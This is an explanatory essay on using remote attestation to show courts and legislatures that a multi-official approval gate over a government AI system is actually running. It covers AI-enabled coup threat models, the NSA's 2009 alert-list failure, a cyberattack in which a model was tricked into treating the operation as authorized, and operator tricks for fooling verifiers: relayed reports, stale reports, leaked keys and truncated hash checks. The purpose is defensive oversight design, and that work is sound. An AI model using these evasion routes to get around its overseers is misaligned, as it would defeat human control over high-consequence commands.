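# Remote attestation as evidence to courts and legislatures that an AI authorization gate is in force

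## The authorization gate and why an overseer cannot take it on trust

In remote attestation, a computer sends a signed report of the software it has loaded to someone elsewhere, who compares the report with what the computer should be running. Cloud customers use this to confirm that a rented machine has started the software they chose. A court or legislature could use it to check whether a government agency's AI system operates behind the controls the agency describes.

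An authorization gate is software that blocks a high-consequence command to an AI system until it has verified the required approvals. US defense policy already requires human judgment over the use of force, but Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that the policy supplies no mechanism for this. A gate would provide one. Oktenli wants the check outside the AI model, because someone who can shape a model's inputs can often influence what it treats as permitted. In a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, the attackers had tricked a capable model into treating the operation as an authorized defensive exercise. Oktenli also wants the default to be inaction, so that a command without timely approval expires, even if nobody has objected.

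An overseer (a court, legislature, inspector or auditor outside the agency) usually cannot examine the machines. It depends on what the operator (the agency or contractor that runs them) tells it.

### A gate that needs three of five officials

A hypothetical security agency uses a large AI model to run operations on computer networks and direct unmanned aircraft. Staff can give it routine commands, such as summarizing reports or checking a server for intruders, without approval. A statute requires 3 of 5 named officials to approve any command to break into a computer outside the government, open surveillance on a person inside the country, or release a weapon before the model carries it out. The five officials are the agency's director, general counsel and inspector general, a senior military officer, and a senior justice department lawyer.

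Every command to the model passes through the gate. When a staff member enters a command on the statutory list, the gate holds it and sends its exact wording to all five officials. Those who agree approve it with a personal smart card. The gate checks each approval against its stored list of officials, confirms that the approvals refer to the same wording, and counts them. Once it counts three, it releases the command to the model. If an hour passes first, it discards the command and records the refusal. Any three of the five officials can approve a command, so the agency can still act when two are absent, but no two officials can release a command by themselves.

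The gate depends largely on a small settings file, which holds the approval threshold of 3, the details of the five smart cards and the list of restricted commands. A person with control of the machine could change the 3 to a 1 in a few seconds, and the screens would look the same afterwards. The general counsel might eventually notice that fewer requests were coming in.

### Why people outside the agency care

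*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most alarming reason not to take the gate on trust. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They note that even dictators need soldiers to obey and civil servants to process their orders, and some of these people refuse or stall. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes. If AI systems that answer to one leader or a small group replace those people, that source of resistance disappears.

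Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect pressure for systems that follow the law, and they do not think developers would build blindly loyal ones by default. They worry about confusion and haste. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which prevails when the two conflict. One rule they propose is that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the ordinary hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking officials, perhaps with a judicial veto. The 3-of-5 gate applies this rule on a small scale.

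The coup scenarios are open to doubt because they assume AI far more capable than anything that existed when they were published in April 2025, and the military routes also assume wide deployment of AI in the armed forces. But the case for a gate does not depend on these scenarios. The same gate would also hinder an official who quietly orders surveillance of a political rival, which is a more familiar problem than a coup.

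A harder objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup is strong enough to remove the gate. Forethought concedes this for many of its safeguards, and replies that removal becomes costly once other powerful people have a stake in the safeguard and can resist. That seems right as far as it goes, but resistance depends on somebody noticing. If the operator can take the gate out on a Tuesday night and nobody outside learns of it, the cost is close to zero. So the value of the gate as a check on leaders rests heavily on whether outsiders can tell that it is still there. (It rests on the choice of officials too. Five people who all owe their posts to the same leader are a weak check, however well the software works.)

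The company that built the model is badly placed to notice when the gate is not in force. Forethought observes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which leaves the company without records of how the agency uses its product. It also observes that legislatures often lack both access and technical capacity.

### What an overseer has to go on

In court, the usual evidence is an official's sworn declaration that the gate exists and that staff cannot bypass it. The penalty for perjury discourages lying but does not prevent honest mistakes, and a senior official will rarely have examined the server in person.

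American courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume that officials have done their jobs properly. When an agency hands over the record behind a decision, "no one asks: 'Is this really the record?'", as a Justice Department veteran puts it in Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for deference doctrine* (2025). A court will not consider a complaint that something is missing from the record unless the challenger first produces some evidence of the gap. The practical argument for this rule is that it keeps judges out of endless minutiae. The drawback, as Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) explains, is that courts do not allow discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence between parties, to probe whether an agency's stated reasons are true. A challenger who suspects that someone has altered a gate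 would have trouble getting far enough in court to find out.

Courts are increasingly willing to set the presumption aside, according to Just Security (2026), whose list of relevant cases had reached 90 by March 2026. A lawsuit over access to personal data at the Social Security Administration by staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, shows one reason. On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department filed a notice correcting what it had told the court. In *Bonus 203*, the law professor Steve Vladeck counted six material misrepresentations that the notice corrected, five of which came from declarations by agency personnel. Democracy Forward (2026), which represents the challengers, says one false assurance was that technical safeguards kept private and commercial servers from connecting with the agency's systems. According to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits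 even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026), team members had shared data on outside servers and could still see data after a judge temporarily halted their access.

Legislators mostly have to rely on what agencies tell them. Eleven days after that notice, the two leaders of the Senate Finance Committee (2026), which oversees Social Security, wrote to the agency asking for details of what it had just disclosed to the court. New legislation would not necessarily reduce that reliance much. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence AI, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would include test summaries and "a description of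 key safeguards", and a yearly briefing would follow. The bill also demands logs good enough to support an investigation. These requirements would be a real improvement on no disclosure, but the committees would still receive a description written by the department whose safeguards it describes. The Institute for Law & AI goes further and proposes that Congress itself approve deployments in designated high-risk areas.

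Auditors can ask for design papers, test results and the gate's own log. But the operator usually holds the log, and it lists only the commands that went through the gate. A command sent to the model by another route would leave no entry.

The remaining option is inspection. A visiting expert can watch a test in which two officials approve a command and the gate refuses it, which is better evidence than any description. But the operator can restart the machine with other software after the visit. Even during the visit, the expert cannot see which version is running and has to query the machine itself. A tampered gate can display the approved version number as easily as an untampered gate can.

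### The NSA's alert list

The best-documented case of a court relying on a false description of a software control dates from 2009, and nobody has shown that it involved a deliberate lie. The court was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves US intelligence surveillance in secret. Since May 2006 it had allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect bulk telephone records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not of what they said. Because nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation, the court allowed NSA analysts to search the archive only with a telephone identifier, such as a number, for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to specified terrorist groups.

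Judge Reggie Walton's order of March 2, 2009 describes what had been happening instead (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). Before the program began, the NSA had built an "alert list" of identifiers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day an automated process compared the list with the incoming records and flagged matches. Most of the identifiers had never met the court's standard. On January 15, 2009, 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, or about 11 percent, had approval.

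The NSA had told the court something different. In its first report, in August 2006, the NSA wrote that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number had met the standard. It said that each domestic number had either court approval or direct contact with an approved number. An NSA lawyer had drafted that passage and circulated it, asking colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Those who knew the system did not correct it, and the NSA repeated a similar description in every report up to December 2008. Neither the court nor any committee caught the error, which came out because the government notified the court in January 2009.

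The government offered two explanations. Some NSA staff had taken the court's limits to cover only "archived" data, meaning records already in certain databases, and not records on their way in. Judge Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", since the NSA itself decided when to archive a record and could have made the rule optional by waiting. The other explanation matters more for AI gates. The NSA's director, Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, told the court in a declaration that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system's architecture. The lawyers who wrote the reports and the engineers who ran the process had used the same words for different things, and neither group realized it. Years later Clapper, in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*, gave the official view as Director of National Intelligence: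 the misstatements were unintentional and arose from complex technology and gaps in shared understanding. If so, threatening the witnesses with heavier penalties would have achieved little. They believed what they signed. (A machine-made report of the loaded software would not have corrected that belief unless someone had also read the code.)

The alert list was one of several failures. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign identifiers without knowing that they were searching those records. The NSA retrained the analysts and changed the software so that users had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst then failed to install the new version and searched with five more unapproved identifiers. Two others used 280 between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new version in place. A second automated tool, whose name is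 redacted, had been searching with unapproved identifiers since 2006, and the NSA did not identify that problem until February 18, 2009.

Two days after that discovery the NSA installed another software block, and the government submitted that the court "need not take any further remedial action". Judge Walton disagreed and refused to accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof of a solution. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that in a separate surveillance matter, a filter meant to prevent excess collection had not worked since its site went live on July 30, 2008, and the NSA established this only in January 2009. In the same matter, a patch that might have prevented one violation was missing from a newly deployed system. In both cases the court had heard about software that was not working, or not installed, on the system that needed it, which is the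 problem attestation addresses. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying.

The court let the collection continue, given the government's repeated statements that the program was vital, but took away the NSA's power to decide for itself when to search the data. From March 2 the government had to ask the court's permission case by case. It could search without prior permission only to meet an imminent threat to human life, and then had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Staff could also use the data for technical maintenance and to build compliance tools. To regain its old powers, the government had to complete a full review of the system and file, among other things, an affidavit that its technical fixes had passed testing.

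The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) followed in August. Its main technical remedy, which the NSA called the Emphatic Access Restriction, was in effect an authorization gate. Before running a search, the software looked up the identifier in a central table and refused the search unless the table showed approval. Technicians had tested it for two days with approved and unapproved identifiers and repeated the full tests the following week. The NSA's own oversight staff had then audited the access logs from March to June. This was far better evidence than the court had received in 2006, but it came entirely from the government. General Alexander stated that his declaration rested on personal knowledge, information from subordinates and the advice of counsel.

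The report shows that a gate's effectiveness can depend heavily on what surrounds it. The restriction did not cover a second store of the same records. There the NSA relied on an audit, which had found no improper searches, and planned to move the data later. The review also found that staff had marked about 3,000 domestic identifiers as approved without the legal review that the court required. The NSA reversed those markings early in February, before it installed the gate. If it had not, the gate would have let them all through, because it checked the table but could not check how an entry got there.

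On September 3, 2009, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* lifted the case-by-case requirement and let designated NSA officials approve identifiers again. It also required Justice Department lawyers to review samples of searches and of the reasons for approving identifiers, and barred any new automated search process without the court's consent. On the software fixes, however, the court wrote in a footnote that it "understands from the Declaration" of General Alexander that they would block unapproved searches. More than three years after first authorizing the program, the court was still relying on a declaration, though a much more careful one. Later that month it learned of two new breaches, in which analysts had shared search results with colleagues who lacked the required training. Those were human lapses, not evidence either way about whether the new gate worked.

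### Hashes, signatures, certificates and protected processors

A check that does not run through a general's declaration needs a few basic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters, whether it is a one-line settings file or an AI model of several hundred gigabytes. The same file always yields the same hash. Changing the 3 in the gate's settings to a 1 would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a matching hash. Forethought recommends hashing a model right after training and storing the hash in several safe places, so that people can later confirm that nobody has tampered with the model. A hash only identifies a file, so a matching hash doesn't show that the gate is free of flaws.

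A digital signature shows who endorsed a piece of data, but not whether the data is true. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature that is valid for only one exact text, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The five officials' smart cards work this way, so an approval for one command is not valid for another.

To check a signature, one has to know who owns the public key that verifies it. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on up a chain, until the checker reaches a root key it has decided to trust for reasons outside the chain. Certificates can also control access. In 2009 the NSA shut its automated tools out of the telephone records by deleting their certificates, which the Department of Justice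 described to the court as a kind of "ticket".

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read or alter anything in memory. With a TEE, the processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks the administrator's access to it. The administrator can still switch the program off but, if the hardware works as designed, cannot read or alter it. The processor can also report what the operator loaded into the protected area. This is useful to an overseer because the machine's owner is the party under oversight.

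### The overseer's question in parts

Whether the gate is in force depends on five separate facts, so an agency could answer yes in good faith even while the 3-of-5 rule protected nobody.

1. Is this the reviewed gate? The program has to be the one that independent reviewers examined, with the settings they examined: a threshold of 3, the right five officials, the full list of restricted commands.
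2. Is it in front of this model? An untouched gate is of little use if the operator has replaced the model behind it with a version trained to treat a weapons release as a routine request, or if the gate guards an idle model while the working one takes commands elsewhere.
3. Is it running now? The NSA's broken filter went unrecognized for about half a year. Evidence from the day of an inspection covers that day.
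4. Is it on every copy? A model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can start another copy. The gate on the first machine has no power over commands to the second.
5. Who vouches for the answer? In 2009 it was the head of the agency, relying on subordinates. With attestation it would be the maker of the processor, whoever holds the signing keys, the people who reviewed the gate's code and the person who checks the report, and the overseer needs a reason to believe each of them.

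## How a machine reports what software it started

The gate is one of the last programs to start on the agency's server, and any program that starts before it could load a different gate or alter the right one in memory. So to know which gate is running, an overseer needs a record of the gate and everything that started before it, stored where later programs cannot change the record.

### From power-on to the gate

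A server starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the usual sequence. On the 3-of-5 server it would run like this:

1. Fixed start-up code in the processor's read-only memory runs as soon as the power comes on, and loads the firmware.
2. The firmware prepares the memory and the attached devices, then loads the bootloader.
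3. The bootloader finds the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and loads it.
4. The kernel takes control of the hardware and starts the gate.
5. The kernel then starts the program that runs the AI model.

In measured boot, each startup stage computes a hash of the next one and sends it to a store that software cannot overwrite, then hands over control. On most business PCs, the store is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard. The design is more than twenty years old but still in development. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, the industry specification for these chips, reached version 185 in March 2026.

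The store sits in a separate chip because software cannot reliably check itself. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* that malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch the program off. The chip does very little, partly because its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. It keeps what software sends to it, but does not scan the memory or look for tampering.

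Each stage sends the chip a hash of the next one before running it, so a dishonest program can't keep its own hash out of the record by sending a false one. If someone installs a gate that needs only one approval, the kernel records that gate's hash before the gate runs and can send anything false. If someone instead alters the kernel to send the approved gate's hash whatever it loads, the bootloader has already recorded the altered kernel's hash. Every false entry requires a change one stage earlier, and that change is also recorded.

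This reasoning does not cover the fixed start-up code, which nothing measures. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, state that one must assume the first measurement is correct, and that the TPM's maker cannot guarantee it either. Their guide is for routers and similar equipment, and one of the three works at the NSA. Osborn and Challener want the first code completely write-protected, so that nobody can make it record approved hashes while it loads other software.

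After that first step, the goal is to measure every piece of code that runs during start-up and any settings that affect security. Those settings include the gate's settings file, but its threshold enters the record only if some stage measures the file.

### Adding a measurement that nobody can remove

A TPM has between 8 and 24 registers for measurements. Each has room for a single hash, but one register may have to account for thousands of measurements. The chip therefore folds each new measurement into the value already there:

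**new value = hash(old value joined to new measurement)**

Software can only submit another measurement to the register, not write a value of its choice. Restarting the machine returns the register to its starting value and runs the fixed start-up code again, so the record begins from the same place.

A toy hash, simple enough to work out on a calculator, shows how the rule works. It puts the old value in front of the new measurement to make a six-digit number, divides that number by 877 and keeps the remainder as the new value. The register starts at 000, so a firmware measurement of 412 gives 000412, which leaves 412. A bootloader measurement of 083 then gives 412083, which leaves 770. The table continues with invented measurements for the other files, first with a threshold of 3 approvals in the gate's settings and then with a threshold of 1.

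| What loads | Measurement | Register, threshold of 3 | Register, threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 083 | 770 | 770 |
| Kernel | 659 | 653 | 653 |
| Gate program | 270 | 782 | 782 |
| Gate settings | 538 (for 3) or 116 (for 1) | 254 | 709 |
| Program that runs the model | 941 | 611 | 448 |

Somebody changed one character in one file, which changed the file's measurement from 538 to 116. From that step on, the register's value differs from the expected one, so an overseer who expects 611 receives 448.

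The register's value also depends on the order in which the machine records the software. If it had recorded the gate program before the kernel, the register would have held 682 after those two steps instead of 782.

With the toy rule, the operator could restore the register afterwards by submitting a made-up measurement of 758, which turns 448 back into 611. That is easy because the toy register has fewer than a thousand possible values. The number of possible SHA-256 values has 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that would return the register to a chosen value. Because the hash works in only one direction, measurements "can't be removed", as Arthur and Challener write in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

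Older TPMs use a weaker hash, SHA-1. Researchers have found ways to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest contractor could submit a harmless gate for review and then install a harmful one with the same hash. For this reason, Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which supports SHA-256.

A final value of 448 shows that something is wrong but not what, so the machine also keeps a log that lists each measurement and what it belongs to. Nobody needs to sign the log or lock it away, because anyone can run the listed measurements through the rule and compare the result with the register. If the operator edits the log so that the settings file appears as 538, the calculation gives 611, which doesn't match the 448 still in the register. The log is also useful once an operating system is running. Programs may then start in a slightly different order each time,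 so there may be no single correct final value, and the verifier has to check the log entry by entry.

### A signed program can still be the wrong program

People often confuse measured boot with secure boot, which relies on code signing. In secure boot, the firmware checks the publisher's signature on the bootloader and refuses to start it if the signature is invalid. Later stages can apply the same rule to the programs they load, including the gate. This blocks software from untrusted publishers but does not show remote parties what started.

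Measured boot records all the software that runs as the machine starts, including malware, but doesn't block any of it. Remote attestation then sends the record to someone elsewhere, who can compare it with what should have run.

Suppose the contractor that builds the gate has signed two versions. Version 7 requires three approvals before it releases a command, and independent reviewers have examined it. Version 6, which was for training exercises, requires only one. An administrator installs version 6 on the live server, perhaps by mistake. Secure boot lets it start because the signature is genuine. Measured boot also lets it start, but records its hash. That evidence exists only inside the agency until the server sends its attestation report to the verifier, which finds that the measurement does not match version 7.

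Osborn and Challener call measured boot "a much more comprehensive security measure" than Microsoft's secure boot. As a record it is, but a machine with measured boot alone would run version 6 until somebody looked. The two work better together. Secure boot is good at stopping outsiders, while the measurements can expose insiders who misuse properly signed software, and insiders are the bigger worry when the operator is the party under oversight. (A TPM can also enforce something on the spot by withholding a key unless its registers hold particular values. Microsoft's BitLocker uses this to keep a disk locked if malware has changed the bootloader.)

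### Sending the record to an outsider

The verifier chooses a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server. The TPM combines the nonce with its register values and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The server then returns this signed result, called the attestation report, with the log.

The nonce is a number that the verifier chooses when it asks for a report, so a report saved earlier cannot contain it. Without the nonce, the operator could save a good report on Monday, replace the gate on Tuesday, and send Monday's report to anyone who asked.

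Fedorkow and colleagues list five checks for the verifier to make next, and advise against trusting the machine if any of them fails. The signature must be valid, and the nonce must be the one the verifier sent. The log must reproduce the register values. The entries the verifier considers important must match the reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce. The reply must arrive within a time limit that the verifier's policy sets.

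Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a recently signed report can contain old measurements. The nonce proves only that the report was signed after the verifier chose that number. If the server last started in March, a report signed in June still describes what loaded in March, and detecting any changes since then requires other checks.

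### The five roles in the 3-of-5 example

The document by Birkholz and colleagues is better known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in January 2023 to give different attestation systems a shared vocabulary. It defines five main roles, which apply to the agency's server as follows.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
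| Attester | Produces the evidence | The agency's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware is genuine and measures and signs properly | The makers of the server's chips |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | The independent reviewers who examined the gate |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A technical office that works for the overseer |
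| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The court or legislative committee |

One party can hold several roles. The manufacturer of network equipment, for example, typically acts as both endorser and reference value provider. That arrangement would not suit the gate, because a chipmaker does not know what the statute requires and the contractor that wrote the gate works for the agency.

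A judge would normally see only the verifier's result, so it matters a great deal who the verifier is. If the agency checked its own reports and filed a certificate that they were in order, the court would again be relying on the agency's word, as it did with the NSA's declarations.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester gets a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever needs it. In the "background check" arrangement, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The background check seems better for a court, because in the passport arrangement the agency holds the results and could file the good ones without disclosing a failure.

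The verifier's own software can also be attacked. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking into steps: read the request, decode the evidence, check it against the chipmaker's certificates, compare the measurements with the reference values under a policy, and sign the result. The decoding differs for every kind of chip, and the data comes from the machine being checked. Whoever controls that machine could send a malformed report that exploits a bug in the decoder and takes over the verifier. The *TrustMee* design runs the chip-specific code in isolation and puts that code's hash in the signed result, so an expert for either side in a lawsuit could establish which checking code produced the answer.

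RFC 9334 separates trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. The verifier provides evidence about the machine's trustworthiness, but even after a perfect result, the court has to decide how far to rely on the machine.

### Confidential virtual machines

A large server often runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor manages them. An administrator who controls the hypervisor could let the approved gate start and be measured correctly, then change the 3 to a 1 in memory.

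A confidential virtual machine is a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and detects attempts to swap or replay parts of it.

The measurement works much as it does in a TPM. A small separate processor on the AMD chip loads the virtual machine's initial memory one block at a time and keeps a running value. For each block, it hashes the contents, then hashes the result together with the running value and the block's address, type and access permissions to get the next running value. The final value, which AMD calls the launch digest, therefore changes if the same code is loaded at another address or in another order.

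In a typical set-up, the launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, a small initial set of files, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover disks the system opens later or code it downloads. If the agency keeps the gate on an ordinary disk, the launch digest will be the same whichever gate is there. The agency therefore has to either include the gate in the initial files or have software already covered by the digest measure the gate before starting it. For the second method, Intel's design provides registers that software inside the virtual machine extends with new measurements during start-up. On AMD processors, a virtual TPM can do the same job from a more privileged layer inside the virtual machine that the operating system cannot access.

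The AMD report is about a kilobyte long. Besides the launch digest, it lists the chip's firmware versions, so that a verifier can reject those with known flaws. It also shows whether the virtual machine permits debugging, which must be off because it would give the operator access to the virtual machine. The report identifies the individual chip, unless the cloud provider uses an alternative signing key that hides the chip's identity. The virtual machine can put any data in a 64-byte field, which is where the nonce goes.

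### A separate report from each GPU

The processor's report does not cover everything that handles the agency's commands. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode with its own identity key and measurements, as Gloria Z describes. The link between the processor and the GPU can also be encrypted to protect against eavesdropping.

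*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft led by the research nonprofit MITRE, would require a report from every GPU. A server with eight H100s would send eight GPU reports as well as the one for its confidential virtual machine, and a single failure would fail the whole machine. Each GPU report gives the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its confidential mode is on, but does not identify the AI model the GPU is running.

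Nine genuine reports may describe more than one server, because the operator could combine the processor's report from one machine with old GPU reports from another. To prevent this, Spina and colleagues propose a shared nonce. The GPU's nonce would come from a fixed calculation on the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's random number and the key for the current connection. The verifier can repeat the calculation and so detect a report left over from another session.

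A shared nonce shows that the reports were made in response to the same request, but not that the parts sit in the same machine. An operator could compute the GPU nonce and send it to eight well-configured GPUs in another machine. The software inside the confidential virtual machine ties the GPUs to the processor if it requests the GPU reports itself, checks them, and sends the model's work only over encrypted links to those same GPUs. The launch digest can show that this software is present, but the reviewers have to confirm that it does all this. Spina and colleagues offer their GPU section as guidance, not as a requirement, because chipmakers' methods are still changing.

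### A genuine report from the wrong machine

The corridor trick also works on a whole server. Suppose the agency runs the reviewed gate on server A, which does no work, and the one-approval version on server B, which takes the staff's commands. The verifier sends a nonce to B, which forwards it to A and passes A's signed report back. The signature is genuine, the nonce is right and every measurement matches. The report is also fresh, so a nonce doesn't prevent this kind of relay.

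One remedy is to check the machine's identity. In the design by Fedorkow and colleagues, the manufacturer gives each device two certificates with the same serial number, one for the key that identifies the device on a connection and one for the key that signs its reports. The verifier checks that the device on the connection has the expected serial number and that the report carries the same one. B can forward A's report but cannot prove that it has A's serial number.

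The other remedy is to bind the report to the connection. Secure connections on the internet use a protocol called TLS, in which the server proves that it holds a private key. The confidential virtual machine on A creates such a key inside its protected memory and puts a hash of the matching public key into its attestation report. The nonce and the hash, at 32 bytes each, exactly fill AMD's 64 bytes. The verifier then checks that the public key used in the connection matches the hash in the report. If B uses its own key, the hashes differ. B cannot use A's key, because the private half is in A's protected memory. B could still pass the encrypted traffic through to A, but then the verifier would be communicating with A, and B could not read the messages.

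This protection works only while the key stays secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is possible when the attested key is also the long-lived key behind the service's ordinary TLS certificate. Anyone who obtains a copy of that key can set up an impostor on an ordinary computer, fetch a genuine report that endorses the key, and pass both checks. An agency that created the key outside the virtual machine and loaded it afterwards could easily have kept a copy.

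Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by attesting the temporary key that the server creates for each connection. Their client-side software holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds, and existing applications need no changes. In their tests, small requests took 57 to 66 percent less time than with a tool that wraps the connection in a second, attested tunnel. An overseer who sends a few queries a week would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter if the agency wanted every staff member's terminal to make the same check before sending a command to the gate.

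## From a matching hash to a gate that someone has examined

A report matches its reference value even if the approved files contain a gate that releases a weapon after one approval. Gloria Z separates deployment integrity (a particular program is running unaltered) from software correctness (the program follows its intended policy). Evidence of integrity is often enough for a cloud customer who wrote the program, but a court did not write the gate, so it needs evidence of both.

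Five links connect the hash to the statute.

| Link | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Source code | Reviewers have only machine instructions, which are very hard to read |
| Review | The hash identifies a gate that nobody has compared with the statute |
| Reproducible build | The contractor shows reviewers one program and installs another |
| Published reference value | The verifier has nothing independent to compare the report with |
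| Public release log | The contractor makes a special version for one server and later denies it |

### From source code to the files on the server

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the processor runs and attestation measures. The source code and the machine code have unrelated hashes, so reviewers who have studied the gate's source code cannot tell from an attestation report whether the server is running machine code compiled from it.

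They also have to read more than the gate's code. As Gloria Z points out, a program can be present without running, and other software on the same virtual machine might pass commands straight to the model. Companies that run private AI services try to keep this software to a minimum and leave out remote login and other tools that could alter the system after it starts, which also leaves less to review.

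A reproducible build connects the source to the machine code. Whoever sets it up fixes every input by its hash, including the compiler, the system libraries and the build scripts, and removes anything that varies between runs, such as the date. Anyone who follows the recipe then gets the same file, bit for bit. The reviewers can build the gate from the source they have read and publish the hash of the result as the reference value, without taking the contractor's word for anything. (They still rely on the compiler, since a tampered one would put the same flaw in everybody's copy.)

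Few programs are fully reproducible, and an audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing shows why that matters. The system uses AI to summarize people's encrypted messages inside TEEs, which should stop even Meta, WhatsApp's owner, from reading them. Like an overseer, its users need protection from the company that runs the machines. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) reports that the audit found 28 issues, 8 of them of high severity, after 12 engineer-weeks with full access to the source code.

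One of the eight was that nobody could reproduce the virtual machine's software from source. Meta staff compiled its bootloader by hand and kept it in an internal store. Hess and colleagues describe how a single engineer could exploit this. The bootloader should check all 32 bytes of each hash for the files it loads next. During a legitimate update, the engineer swaps in a bootloader that checks only the first 4 bytes. It behaves normally in tests, so the engineer's colleagues approve the new measurement. But 4 bytes have only about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values, so the engineer can generate variations of a malicious file until one passes. Every report would then match an approved reference value while the malicious file ran.

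### What a trusted builder replaces

If exact reproduction fails, a trusted builder can take its place. This service, which the programmers don't control, fetches the source, builds it by a recorded procedure and signs a statement linking the source to the resulting file. Gloria Z gives GitHub Actions, a widely used commercial build service, as an example.

Meta took this route by setting up automated builds that check where each component came from. Hess and colleagues rated the problem partially resolved, because outsiders still cannot confirm the result from the source alone. They also recommended that two engineers from independent teams approve each new measurement before Meta publishes it, one to take responsibility for the change and the other to confirm that the measurement came from the automated build. For the gate, the second person should come from outside both the agency and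 the contractor.

A trusted builder is a weaker safeguard than a reproducible build, because a compromised builder can deceive everyone who relies on it. If the build is reproducible, one honest person who repeats it can expose a mismatch.

### A public log of releases

A release log is a public list of approved versions. It is append-only, meaning its keeper can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. It uses hashes much as a TPM register does, so anyone who saved yesterday's hash can check that today's list still contains yesterday's entries.

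Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the app, when it connects to a server, checks the server's measurements against logs kept by a third party, the internet company Cloudflare. The logs are meant to leave a permanent trace for reviewers to find if anyone registers malicious code, but they do not prevent Meta from registering it.

In the 3-of-5 example, suppose a contractor wanted a one-approval gate on one server. If the contractor logged it, the reviewers would see an entry they had never examined. If the contractor left it out of the log, the server would fail verification. The log would also help in a lawsuit years later by showing which versions were approved on the day of a disputed command.

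The audit found several ways such a log can fail. Meta had more than one log, including test logs that nobody monitored, and the app did not check which log an entry came from. An overseer's verifier with the same flaw could accept the gate's one-approval training version on the live server, because that version has a proper entry in a training log. Entries also never expired, so an engineer could have brought back an old version with a known security hole. Meta fixed both problems, and entries for virtual machine software now expire after three weeks. It did not resolve a third problem, which is that the arrangement depends on the log's keeper being honest. Meta replied that an attacker would need two separate parties to collude.

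### When the source code is classified

An agency will probably object that it cannot publish the gate's source code. Much of the code, such as the part that counts to three, is not sensitive and need not be secret. The list of restricted commands and the details of the officials' cards are more sensitive. If the contractor keeps these in separate files, the public can read the program and only cleared reviewers need to read those files.

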